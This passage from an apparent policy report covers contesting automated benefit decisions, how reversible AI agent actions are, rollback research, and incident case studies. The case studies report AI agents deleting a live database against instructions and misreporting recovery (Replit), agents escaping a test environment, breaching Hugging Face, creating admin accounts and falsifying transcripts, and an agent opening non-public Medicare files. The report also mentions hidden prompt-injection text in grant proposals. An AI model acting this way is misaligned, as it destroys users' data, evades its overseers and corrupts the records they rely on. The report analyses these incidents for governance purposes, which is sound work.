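The household does not need this second proof when the limit of 2,000 is public, since anyone can see that 1,600 is below it. The proof becomes useful if the agency relies on a secret fraud score or a model whose response to a correction nobody can work out by hand. It also fits the Court of Justice's suggestion of telling people how different data would have changed the result, and adds evidence that what they are told is true.

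Stewart proposes that the affected person, not the organisation, should choose which inputs to change when testing a decision. In an invented example, hiring software gives a 58-year-old applicant a score of 0.42, below the threshold of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The employer would have to justify the difference but would not have to hire her. People could request such tests within 30 days of a decision and run up to 50 of them. The organisation would have to use the model version that made the decision. If it had lost that version, the adjudicator could draw conclusions against it.

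Stewart warns that a company could make its software behave better in tests than in real decisions. Proofs make this harder because they can show that the same committed program produced both the original decision and the test result. The program could still contain a special case for well-known test inputs, but a corrected version of a real file would be harder to single out as a test because it looks like any other file.

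The limit of 50 tests is meant to stop people from working out the secret criteria. It protects a complex model better than a simple rule. If the income limit were secret but known to be a whole number up to 10,000, anyone could find it in 14 tests by halving the remaining range each time. An agency with a simple secret rule should therefore have a court or an independent expert run the tests.

Correcting one input at a time can also miss the cause. Suppose the agency had also counted a one-off payment of 700 by mistake, for a total of 3,300. Removing only the duplicate leaves 2,300, and removing only the one-off payment leaves 2,600. Both tests return "not eligible", and the result changes only when the household corrects both errors.

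Even a successful second proof shows only what follows if the household's income was 1,600. Somebody still has to accept the payslips as genuine and order the agency to pay.

### Grounds, reviewers and deadlines

A right to contest can take several forms. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should create such a right for AI decisions, in addition to regulating the systems as a whole. They distinguish four types along two lines: whether the law sets precise rules or an open standard, and whether it emphasises procedure or also gives people substantive rights. For the household, the four types could look like this:

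| | Mainly procedure | Procedure and a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| Precise rules | The household can object within 30 days and gets an answer within 14 | The same, and the agency must restore the benefit if payslips show an income of 2,000 or less |
| Open standard | The agency must give the household a fair chance to object | The same, and the agency must withdraw any unreasonable decision |

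Article 22(3) of the GDPR resembles an open standard with mainly procedural rights, since it sets neither a deadline for the answer nor a test for when the person should win. A household whose payslips would settle the dispute would do best with precise rules and a substantive right. An open standard helps people whose problem nobody foresaw, such as a worker who exceeds the income limit for one month because an employer paid overdue wages. A benefits law can combine both approaches by setting fixed deadlines and automatic correction for factual errors, and leaving other objections to a reviewer's judgement.

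The reviewer must also be free to look beyond the record, because rerunning the decision on the same three records would only repeat the error. The reviewer needs the power to accept new evidence, correct an entry, disregard an unlawful rule or refer it to a court, and order payment. Some of this depends on the software. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, in their work on contestable AI by design, treat contestability as something designers have to plan for. For the agency, this could mean a field for disputed facts, a way for caseworkers to correct a record without erasing the original, and a payment system that accepts a reviewer's order.

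Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* argues that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes, though it acknowledges that humans can respond to new arguments and information in ways that a mechanical process cannot. This is a good reason not to let officials override accurate predictions on instinct, but the argument is weaker in the household's case, where the reviewer has information that the program lacked. An agency can limit the risk of mistakes by requiring reviewers to state which fact or rule they corrected, and by checking a sample of their decisions.

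An appeal that meets every other requirement can still fail because it is late. The error in the household's case came to light after four months, when a 30-day limit would already have expired. If the agency's letter did not list the amounts it counted, the appeal period should start only when the household receives those figures. The household also needs its payments to continue until someone has heard its objection, because it has to live on them while it waits.

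### A record for grant applicants and appeal boards

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes a record that an appeal board can check. A public agency uses a language model to score research proposals but keeps the model and the scoring rubric secret, so that applicants cannot write for the model instead of making a good case. The model runs in protected hardware, which signs a record for each proposal containing:

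- hashes of the submitted file, the cleaned text, the model's full input and its output
- a measurement of the software, model, rubric and prompt, with the hardware's attestation
- a timestamp from a trusted service
- the output itself, with scores, reasons, an estimate of uncertainty and a list of weaknesses

The cleaning step exists because applicants might hide instructions to the model in their files, for example in white text on a white background. The system reports anything suspicious it finds.

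An appeal board can use the record to confirm that the approved model and rubric processed the submitted file, that nobody changed the scores afterwards, and that the evaluation took place before the dispute. An applicant who kept the file can compare its hash with the one in the record, which would expose a swapped or outdated submission.

The cleaning step could give an applicant grounds for appeal. It keeps only readable text and section structure, so a proposal that depends on a diagram could lose its main argument before it reaches the model. The record contains only a hash of the cleaned text, so the applicant would have to ask the agency for the text itself.

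The record does not show whether the scores were right, the rubric was fair or the project should be funded. A human panel makes the funding decision, and the agency records it separately. An applicant can therefore learn that the agency used its approved rubric but has little basis for arguing that the rubric undervalues a field of research. Under the proposal, the board verifies evaluations and handles appeals, but the proposal does not specify whether the board may see the rubric, order a new evaluation or overturn the panel's decision.

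Under the proposal, an independent body would preferably keep the list of approved versions, because the agency would have a conflict of interest. The agency could approve an unsuitable model, and every record would correctly confirm that model's use. The proposal has not been trialled, so nobody yet knows whether applicants or boards would find these records useful.

### The Post Office's Horizon records

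The Horizon scandal in the United Kingdom shows what can happen when a court accepts computer records that the accused cannot effectively challenge. The Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. If a branch held less cash than Horizon calculated, the subpostmaster who ran it had to make up the difference. The Post Office treated unexplained shortfalls as evidence of theft, fraud or false accounting, and brought many of the prosecutions itself.

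Many of the shortfalls came from errors in Horizon. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained numerous bugs, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Subpostmasters could see their own branch's transactions, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the technical records and knew of errors at other branches. In 2021 the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to disclose information that cast doubt on Horizon's reliability.

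The law made this imbalance worse. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the party presenting computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly, until Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts in England and Wales now presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). According to EWI (2025), an institute for expert witnesses, the burden shifts to the party relying on the computer once someone shows that the software may have been faulty. But a subpostmaster usually needed the Post Office's own records to show that.

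Sources differ on how many people Horizon affected. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, while Howl's *Without professional standards in tech, an AI Post Office scandal is inevitable* reports more than 900 prosecutions. Howl also quotes the public inquiry's finding that it is "almost impossible to ascertain" how many people suffered because of Horizon's data.

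In 2024 Parliament passed an act to quash the Post Office convictions as a group instead of leaving each person to appeal. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that 611 convictions were quashed under the act. Another 174 people had not answered letters asking for information to help officials decide whether the act covered them. A lawyer for the victims suggested that trauma, fear and mistrust left many unable to deal with the letters. An agency that has wronged people may therefore need someone else to contact them.

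Records were plentiful. According to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*, the police now hold eight million documents about the scandal. A tamper-evident log with its hashes stored externally could have exposed remote changes to the accounts, if the system logged them. But as in the household's case, all three tools would have accepted the faulty data, and the prosecution could have shown the tools' results to a jury. The subpostmasters needed the list of known errors, an expert with access to the system, and a court that made the Post Office show its figures were reliable.

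The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025, but reform was still incomplete in March 2026. The ministry wanted any change to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not data that a device merely records. This line may be hard to draw, since Horizon both recorded transactions and calculated the shortfalls.

An amendment to the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill*, proposed by Baroness Chakrabarti, would have restored section 69, requiring prosecutors to offer a reasonable demonstration that the hardware and software were reliable. In the March debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot said the minister seemed determined to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation. Lord Beamish objected that this would leave the presumption in place and asked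 whether the government would also change the rules for civil cases.

Rules that gave defendants early access to error reports and change logs could remove much of the imbalance even if the presumption survived. But if they applied only to criminal trials, they would not help a subpostmaster whom the Post Office sued for a debt, or a household appealing against the loss of a benefit. If section 69 were restored, a prosecutor might offer a zk-SNARK to show that a system was reliable. The court should then also ask for the system's error history, because such a proof does not show that the code is free of errors.

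## Deciding before execution what can be undone

Before the agency lets software stop a benefit, it should work out which effects it could undo later, how, and how long that would remain possible, because a household that wins its appeal gets back only what the agency can still restore. Effects that it could not undo need a check or a pause before execution.

### Four senses of "irreversible"

An action is irreversible if nobody can reverse its effect or adequately compensate for it. In practice people use the word in four senses:

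- Technically, an action is irreversible if nobody has the means to restore the earlier state. Deleting the only copy of a payslip is an example.
- Legally, it is irreversible if the law no longer lets anyone restore that state, for instance because the deadline for an appeal has passed.
- At acceptable cost, it is irreversible if restoring the state would do more damage than the error. An agency could load yesterday's backup of its whole database to correct one entry, but it would lose a day's work on every other case.
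- For the person affected, it is irreversible if the repair does not give back what they lost. A late payment does not undo a winter without heating.

An action can be irreversible in one sense and reversible in another. A cryptocurrency network usually has no function for taking back a transfer, but a court can order the recipient to return the money. For each thing the household lost, the table shows whether anyone can still restore it.

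| Loss | Technically | Legally | At acceptable cost | For the household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its status as eligible | Yes | Yes, by a new decision | Yes | Yes, if nobody outside the agency acted on the wrong status |
| 1,200 in benefits | Yes | Yes, if the law allows back payments | Yes | Partly, because the money comes up to four months late |
| Its home | Only while the home is empty | Not once a new tenant has a lease | Not if someone would have to buy out the new tenant | No, even if it finds a similar home elsewhere |

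The answers also change over time. On the day of the order, the agency could have prevented every loss by cancelling it. After the first missed rent, a payment of 300 and perhaps a late fee would have been enough. Labelling the order to stop payment "reversible" is therefore incomplete without a time limit, which here is roughly when the landlord ends the lease.

### Classes for the actions of AI agents

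AI agents raise the same question for every tool they use. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have in each. This report adds the examples from a benefits agency.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading the pay records | Act alone |
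| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Editing a draft letter | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Holding back a payment for a few days | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing an account that only another office can reopen | Ask each time |
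| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Telling an employer that the household is under investigation | Never act alone |

An earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, the agent already has the authority to put it back, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. An audit log can supply the record, but it cannot grant the authority, and it cannot help if an outsider, such as an employer, has already seen the change.

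The researchers labelled 536 tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. They labelled 333 as having no outside effect and 115 of the other 203, or 57%, as irreversible. These labels are drafts written with AI assistance. When one of the two researchers rated a sample of 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, his ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools and were stricter for 67. The sample included all 31 tools labelled restorable, but he rated only two tools in the sample as restorable. Much of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might notice the change and who would carry out the recovery.

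The classifier assigned the expected class in all 738 test cases. Because the researchers derived the expected classes from the classifier's own rules, this shows only that the program follows those rules. The classifier puts unrecognised tools in R4, which is a safe default as long as someone is available to approve them.

### The reversibility ratio

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four similar classes: idempotent (in their sense, actions that change nothing outside the agent), reversible, compensable and irreversible. For a task *T* with a set of available tools *A*, they define the reversibility ratio as

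ρ(*T*) = |{*a* ∈ *A* : *a* is idempotent or reversible}| / |*A*|

Suppose the benefits agency's agent has eight tools. Three only read data, two make changes that the agent can exactly undo (writing a draft and setting a reminder), two are compensable (sending a letter and holding back a payment), and one permanently deletes files. The ratio is 5/8, or 0.625.

The ratio is easy to calculate before the agent starts, but it is a poor measure of danger. If the agency added eight more read-only tools, the ratio would rise to 13/16, or 0.81, and the agent could still delete every file. Zhai and colleagues also infer that an agent taking *n* actions will on average take at least (1 − ρ) · *n* whose effects take some effort or money to undo. This holds only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often, but most agents read far more often than they delete.

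Their main argument does not depend on the ratio. Once an agent has sent a letter that conflicts with a later correction, a better model or plan cannot remove the need for a second letter. If the agent has deleted the only copy of some data, no plan can fully satisfy a correction that requires that data. Designers can reduce these problems only by changing the tools or moving the irreversible steps to the end of the task.

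### What happens when someone tries to undo an action

Zhai and colleagues give creating a file as an example of a reversible action, since the agent can delete the file. Experiments by Waghmare and Sufi show how this can go wrong. They had a program create a database table, added a row on behalf of a second user, and then undid the program's action by deleting the table. The database looked exactly as it had at the start, but the second user's row was gone.

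The same thing happened with text files. When someone had edited another paragraph after the agent's change, restoring the saved copy erased the later edit in all four test files. A procedure that compared the versions removed only the agent's change. If both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In the household's case, if an agency restored its records to their state before the faulty import, it might erase a change of address that the household had reported since.

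Recovery also depended on small details of the software. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a simple form field in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor. The tests used small, artificial files and one browser setup each, so they don't give a general success rate, but they do show that an undo command is a poor reason to let an agent act alone.

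*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system for agents that operate ordinary applications by clicking and typing. TaskVM marks each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. Before a rollback, it shows the user which steps it would restore and which effects it cannot undo automatically. A separate program then checks new screenshots, because agents often report success too early.

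TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of six trials. Two ordinary agents, which had no undo function, never restored it in three and five trials respectively. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the agent that acted directly on screenshots. In a separate study of 37 people, participants felt more in control of recovery and trusted the system more, even though the researchers had kept the agents' results identical. An agency should therefore not treat users' confidence in an undo function as evidence that it works.

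*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found a rollback mechanism in 27 of them, or 6%. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after data had gone wrong, or what resources it took. The count combines three different abilities: correcting the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider the last even rarer, and it is the one a benefits agency needs most. Their review does not cover every relevant work, but they searched specifically for rollback, so a poorly targeted search is unlikely to explain the low count.

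### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. According to his posts at the time, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. When he asked about recovery, the agent said a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

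The deletion went through because Lemkin's instruction was only text in the agent's prompt. The database did not enforce it, and no other program required approval. Nobody had checked the agent's answer that the data could not be recovered against the backups. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still restore. The opposite mistake would have been worse, because an agent that wrongly reports a working backup could lead its user to approve a permanent deletion.

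Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. Waghmare and Sufi propose a rule that would also have helped. It counts a deletion as restorable only if the software has confirmed that a saved copy exists before running the command. Otherwise, the deletion goes back to its stricter class. Organisations should also regularly restore a backup to a spare machine to check that it can be loaded.

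### Compensating transactions

Where exact restoration is impossible, designers can prepare a compensating step in advance, an idea that comes from databases. A database transaction normally takes effect completely or not at all, and the database may lock the data involved until it ends, so a task that lasts hours or days can keep other users waiting. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a task into a series of shorter transactions, called a saga, and giving each one a compensating transaction that counteracts it. The database guarantees that either the whole series succeeds or the compensating transactions amend the part that ran.

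If a saga has the steps T₁, T₂ and T₃ and the third fails, the system runs T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁, where C₂ and C₁ compensate for the first two steps in reverse order. The benefits agency could set up the end of a benefit in the same way:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mark the household as ineligible | Mark it as eligible again |
| 2 | Hold back this month's 300 | Pay the 300 |
| 3 | Tell the housing office that the benefit has ended | Send a correction |

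If a caseworker discovers the duplicate after step 3, the software sends the correction, pays the money and changes the status. But each step takes effect as soon as it is complete, before the whole saga ends. The housing office may already have cancelled the household's rent subsidy, and a correction does not automatically restore it. The agency should therefore delay step 3 until the household has had time to object.

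Compensation also differs from copying back an old value. In an example from the original paper, a program that cancels a flight reservation subtracts one from the current number of reservations instead of restoring the earlier number, because other customers may have booked in the meantime. Adjusting the current data in this way would have saved the second user's row in the database experiment.

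A compensating step can fail, for instance because the household has closed its bank account. The software then has to keep trying and alert a person. An agency that never tests this part of the program will find out whether it works only when a household is waiting for its money.

### Choices before a final effect

Systems that control agents can do more than allow or block an action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* lists six alternatives: pausing the action, passing it to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, changing the action, deferring it until a condition is met, and rolling it back. For a single decision such as stopping a benefit, the main choices are these:

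| Choice | How it works | Does it catch the duplicate? |
|---|---|---|
| Run at once | The order takes effect immediately | No |
| Require a proof or rule check | The payment system rejects orders that lack a valid one | Only if a rule bans counting a month's pay twice |
| Ask a person | An official approves each order | Yes, if the official compares the pay records |
| Delay | The order takes effect after a set period | Yes, if the household sees the figures and objects |
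| Escrow | A third party holds the disputed money | No |
| Stages | The agency starts with a few cases | Probably, if someone checks those cases |

Requiring a proof protects households only if the payment system itself verifies the proof and cannot accept an order without one. The proof must also specify the household, the month and the action, or an official could attach an old valid proof to a new order.

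Escrow suits disputes in which both sides can wait, such as an argument over a builder's invoice. It would keep the household's 300 safe each month, but the household could not use that money to pay the rent. Similarly, an agency can move a file to a protected folder for 30 days before erasing it. This works well because the delay does not harm the file, although the agency has to protect the personal data in it for another month.

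Working in stages helps most with errors that affect many people. Suppose the faulty import duplicates a pay record in 2% of cases. If the agency runs the new software on 50 households first and checks them all by hand, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one duplicate (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). With 200 households, the chance is 98%. An error that affects one in 100,000 cases would almost certainly go undetected.

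While a decision is delayed, a household that already receives the benefit continues to be paid, but a new applicant with no other income receives nothing and can lose their home as easily as a household whose benefit is stopped. The agency should therefore delay whichever outcome is harder to undo. It might pay the new applicant provisionally and check the details afterwards, accepting that it will not recover every payment made in error. When a bank sees signs that a thief is emptying an account, the same reasoning favours blocking transfers at once, because the bank can lift the block later but may never recover the money.

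### Results that stand unless someone disproves them

Some blockchain systems make a delay part of the verification itself. They accept the result of a calculation without checking it, but the result becomes final only if nobody disproves it within a challenge period. Engineers call these systems optimistic because they assume that the operator is honest until someone shows otherwise. Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, describe how this works for machine-learning models, where the challenge period is typically seven days:

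1. The operator publishes the result, with a deposit at stake.
2. Anyone can repeat the calculation. A person who gets a different result can file a challenge and has to put down a bond, which discourages frivolous challenges.
3. The two sides compare their intermediate results to find where they first differ. They can check the midpoint, continue with the half that contains the first difference, and repeat this until a single step remains.
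4. A program on the blockchain carries out that one step and determines who is right. If the operator was wrong, it loses its deposit.

Each round halves the range of steps still to be checked, so a dispute over a million steps takes only about 20 rounds. For a language model, the two sides first find the layer where their results differ, then the matrix multiplication within it.

The method takes little computation because most results are never challenged, but it depends on at least one honest person repeating the calculation in time. That person needs access to the inputs, which is a problem when they are private, and software that gives exactly the same result on every machine. Chan and colleagues, who work for a company in this field, also object that a week is too long for interactive uses. In their design, signed statements from hardware make a result provisionally final in less than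 a second, but random proofs and challenges can still overturn it later. They tested this design only in simulations. A provisional result may be good enough to display, but an agency should not stop a benefit because of one, since a successful challenge would correct the record but not undo what others had done in the meantime.

In the household's case, a challenge of this kind would fail, because repeating the calculation gives 2,600 again. A zk-SNARK would make the seven-day wait unnecessary, but it wouldn't check whether the records are correct either. The household needs a period in which it can challenge the records themselves, long enough for a letter to arrive and for someone to find the payslips.

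### When a review is worth its cost

Whether a person should check each decision depends largely on how much damage a mistake would do. Suppose 2% of the agency's orders to stop a benefit are wrong, a review catches 80% of the wrong ones, and each review costs 60. These numbers are invented. The average saving per review is the error rate times the share of errors caught times the loss from each error:

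| | Home at risk | Repairable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a wrong decision | 50,000 | 500 |
| Average saving per review | 0.02 × 0.8 × 50,000 = 800 | 0.02 × 0.8 × 500 = 8 |
| Cost of the review | 60 | 60 |
| Net result | 740 gained | 52 lost |

The review saves money if a wrong decision costs more than 3,750 on average. If the average cost is lower, the agency would do better to correct mistakes quickly afterwards.

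The result depends on the size of the loss, which nobody knows exactly. If only one in ten wrongly stopped households loses its home and the others suffer little harm, the average loss is 5,000 and each review saves 80. That still covers the review's cost of 60, but not the cost of a long delay. If the agency pays every household for another month while it reviews the case, it spends 300 on each of the 98% who are not entitled to the money, or an average of 294 per decision, and may recover little of it.

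Continuing payments only for households that object is much cheaper. Suppose one household in ten objects, including all those whose benefit the agency stopped by mistake. The agency pays for a month's benefit and a review in 10% of cases, which costs at most 36 per decision and still saves 80. If only half of the wrongly treated households object, the saving falls to 40 and the arrangement barely pays for itself. A clear letter that lists the three pay records is therefore worth money to both the agency and the household.

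Better numbers would not fix a weakness in the calculation, which is that the agency pays for the review but the household bears the loss of 50,000. An agency that considers only its own budget would never review anything, even in the first column of the table. An average saving across thousands of cases also does not help a family that loses its home. Legislators and courts have therefore set some minimum protections that do not depend on an agency's estimate.

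### A hearing before the payments stop

The best-known example is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the US Supreme Court examined New York City's practice of stopping welfare payments before offering a full hearing. The Court held that the Constitution requires a hearing before the payments stop, because someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while waiting to be heard.

The agency must give its reasons before the hearing, which does not have to resemble a trial. The recipient may present evidence in person, question opposing witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial official must decide based on the evidence at the hearing and explain the result. At such a hearing, the household could have compared its payslips with the agency's three records before missing any rent.

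The Court accepted that some people would receive money they were not entitled to and that the state would not recover all of it. It suggested prompt hearings to limit the loss. Justice Hugo Black warned in his dissent that agencies would respond by investigating new applicants more thoroughly before paying them, so people in need would wait longer for their first payment. His argument is a reason to measure delays for new applicants as well, but it does not show that stopping payments before a hearing would do less harm.

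The ruling does not cover every benefit. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed the government to end disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because these benefits do not depend on financial need. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error together with the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including its costs. These factors closely match the loss, error rate, share of errors caught and cost of review in the calculation above, although the Court did not reduce them to a formula.

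Other rules suspend a decision once someone appeals. In SNAP, the programme behind CalFresh, a household that asks for a hearing within the notice period can generally keep its benefits until the hearing is decided, but may have to repay them if it loses. German administrative law generally suspends a decision when someone objects. Germany's law on basic income support for job-seekers has long made an exception for decisions that withdraw or cut the benefit, so recipients have to ask a court to suspend them. The exception protects public money, but it applies when recipients are least able to wait.

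### A stop switch for smart contracts

A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that carries out an agreement automatically. If nobody has built in a way to stop it, it can keep making payments after everyone involved has noticed a mistake. Article 36 of the EU's Data Act addresses this only for smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the article's requirements include access controls, an archive of the transactions and the code, and a mechanism for safely ending or interrupting the contract.

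The article has applied since September 2025, but the European Commission wants to abolish it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) reproduces the Commission's reasons: key terms such as "robustness" lack clear definitions and harmonised standards, and a stop mechanism may be incompatible with public blockchains whose records nobody can change. Brando Benifei, who drafted the opinion, wants to keep the article, arguing that removing it would take away minimum safeguards that keep these contracts secure and controllable.

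The article was still in force in November 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on the package on 21 October. Talks with the Parliament can begin only when it has agreed its own position, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary of 10 November, still described the Council's text as a negotiating position.

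The Commission's objection about blockchains seems too broad. Programmers can include a function that stops further payments even if nobody can change the record, and many smart contracts have one. Such a function creates a new risk, since whoever holds the key to it can also stop payments that are due. Requiring several independent people to agree would reduce that risk but slow the response to an emergency.

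Article 36 would do little for the household, even with a working stop switch. It does not apply to benefit payments, and stopping a program prevents further transactions but does not reverse those already made. A benefits agency also needs a switch that restarts a payment while a dispute is under way.

### When approval becomes routine

Human review works only if the reviewer examines the case. If 98% of the orders are correct, an official who approves everything without looking will be right 98% of the time, and nothing in the daily work will reveal that the official isn't looking. With the invented numbers above, reviewing a decision that puts a home at risk is no longer worthwhile when the share of errors caught falls from 80% to below 6%.

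Agents can produce many such requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classifier to recorded runs of an AI agent from 2025 to see how often the classifier would have asked for permission. In 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked 1,904 times. Of the 770 runs in which the agent had completed its task, only 119 would have finished without a request. The gain in safety is harder to judge. The classifier would have asked about the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular step, while a simpler rule that asked before every change would have asked in 18 of them. All 11 additional cases depended on the assumption that an agent can leak data by visiting a web page. The study also included no people, so it cannot show whether anyone would have refused the harmful requests.

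Reviewers can concentrate on fewer cases if the agency selects them by how hard the decision is to undo. Drafts and reminders need no approval. A payment that the agency holds for three days can go ahead without approval, within a fixed budget. An order that could make someone lose their home should go to an official, who sees the three pay records side by side with their reference numbers. Asking the official to enter the number of separate payments, instead of clicking "approve", makes it harder to skip the comparison.

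The agency can also measure how well the reviews work by adding invented cases with known errors to the officials' queue. If the officials catch 16 of 20 duplicated pay records, the assumed 80% is plausible, although such a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. If they catch only one, the approval step costs 60 per case and protects almost nobody. The test cases must never reach the payment system, so the agency has to give them a marker that the software can read but the officials cannot see.

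## What can be done after an irreversible execution

By the time the household wins its appeal, other people are living in its home, and nothing the agency orders can change that. The agency still has seven tasks, roughly in this order:

| Step | What documentation contributes | What it does not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Stop repetition | The version of the software that caused the error | Someone with the power to switch it off |
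| Preserve the record | Published hashes that expose later changes | Events that nobody logged |
| Find everyone affected | A way to search other cases for the same error | Cases whose data the agency has already deleted |
| Notify them | The figures to put in the letter | A current address |
| Compensate | The amount withheld, and for how long | The value of a lost home |
| Assign responsibility | Who approved what, and when | A legal duty and a body willing to enforce it |
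| Correct the system | Old cases on which to test the repair | The decision to pay for it |

The first two steps can conflict, because switching off a program may erase what it held in memory. The agency should plan for this by having the program write its log elsewhere as it runs. If the agency has to choose, it should stop the program, since another household could lose its benefit while staff copy files.

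### Stopping and preserving: the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents took credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face could replace the credentials but could not undo the copying.

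OpenAI had records of earlier trouble. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using a software store as a message board in the same kind of test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the store, the company took it offline and kept a copy of its contents. Incident-response leaders did not yet realise how significant the messages were, and testing resumed on 7 July. The events that led to the breach began the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

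The alert of 27 June worked as a log should, but no rule obliged anyone to stop the test and find out what the messages meant. A benefits agency needs such a rule too. For example, the rule could require the agency to suspend all orders based on an import after two confirmed duplicates from that import.

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. On 20 July it stopped the tests, disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

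OpenAI and Hugging Face had to compare records to work out that they were investigating the same incident, because neither company's log was enough to establish the connection. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had already reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without knowing whose model was behind them. OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of these credentials during its own response.

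OpenAI also let outsiders examine its records. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had access to about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. From these they established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

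The researchers also estimated how much of the agents' activity on the board was missing from their transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random, searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one, and concluded that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the activity. Any investigator with two overlapping records can use this method. For example, a benefits agency could pick 100 stopped payments from its bank's records and look for the matching orders in its log.

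Some of the evidence was unreliable because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts to make it look as if they had run a different command. The cases the researchers found were all small tests and easy to spot. The researchers found no successful deletion of messages or transcripts, but they could not rule it out because agents had gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems before the company copied the board. Hashes held by an outsider would have shown whether the transcripts had changed after the hashes were made.

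The transcripts were also too long for people to read, so the researchers left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. METR acknowledges that the model may have made errors nobody caught or misled the researchers. Even with the agents' help, the work took six days on site and about $400,000 in computing credits. An organisation that logs everything should therefore also budget for reviewing the logs.

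### Finding and telling the people affected: the Medicare portal

In June 2026, another OpenAI agent, assigned to research public spending on medicine, got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath using nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The day counts below are based on the article's dates.

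| Australian date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
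| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the delay before notification as 84 days, counted from the breach on 18 June (US time) to the email's arrival on 10 September (Australian time).

For the first 54 days, OpenAI had records of the breach but nobody had searched them for it. The company then found the breach in a review of billions of agent runs, but took another 29 days to tell the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Its email to the agency went to an inbox for security tips from the public and sat unread for almost 36 hours.

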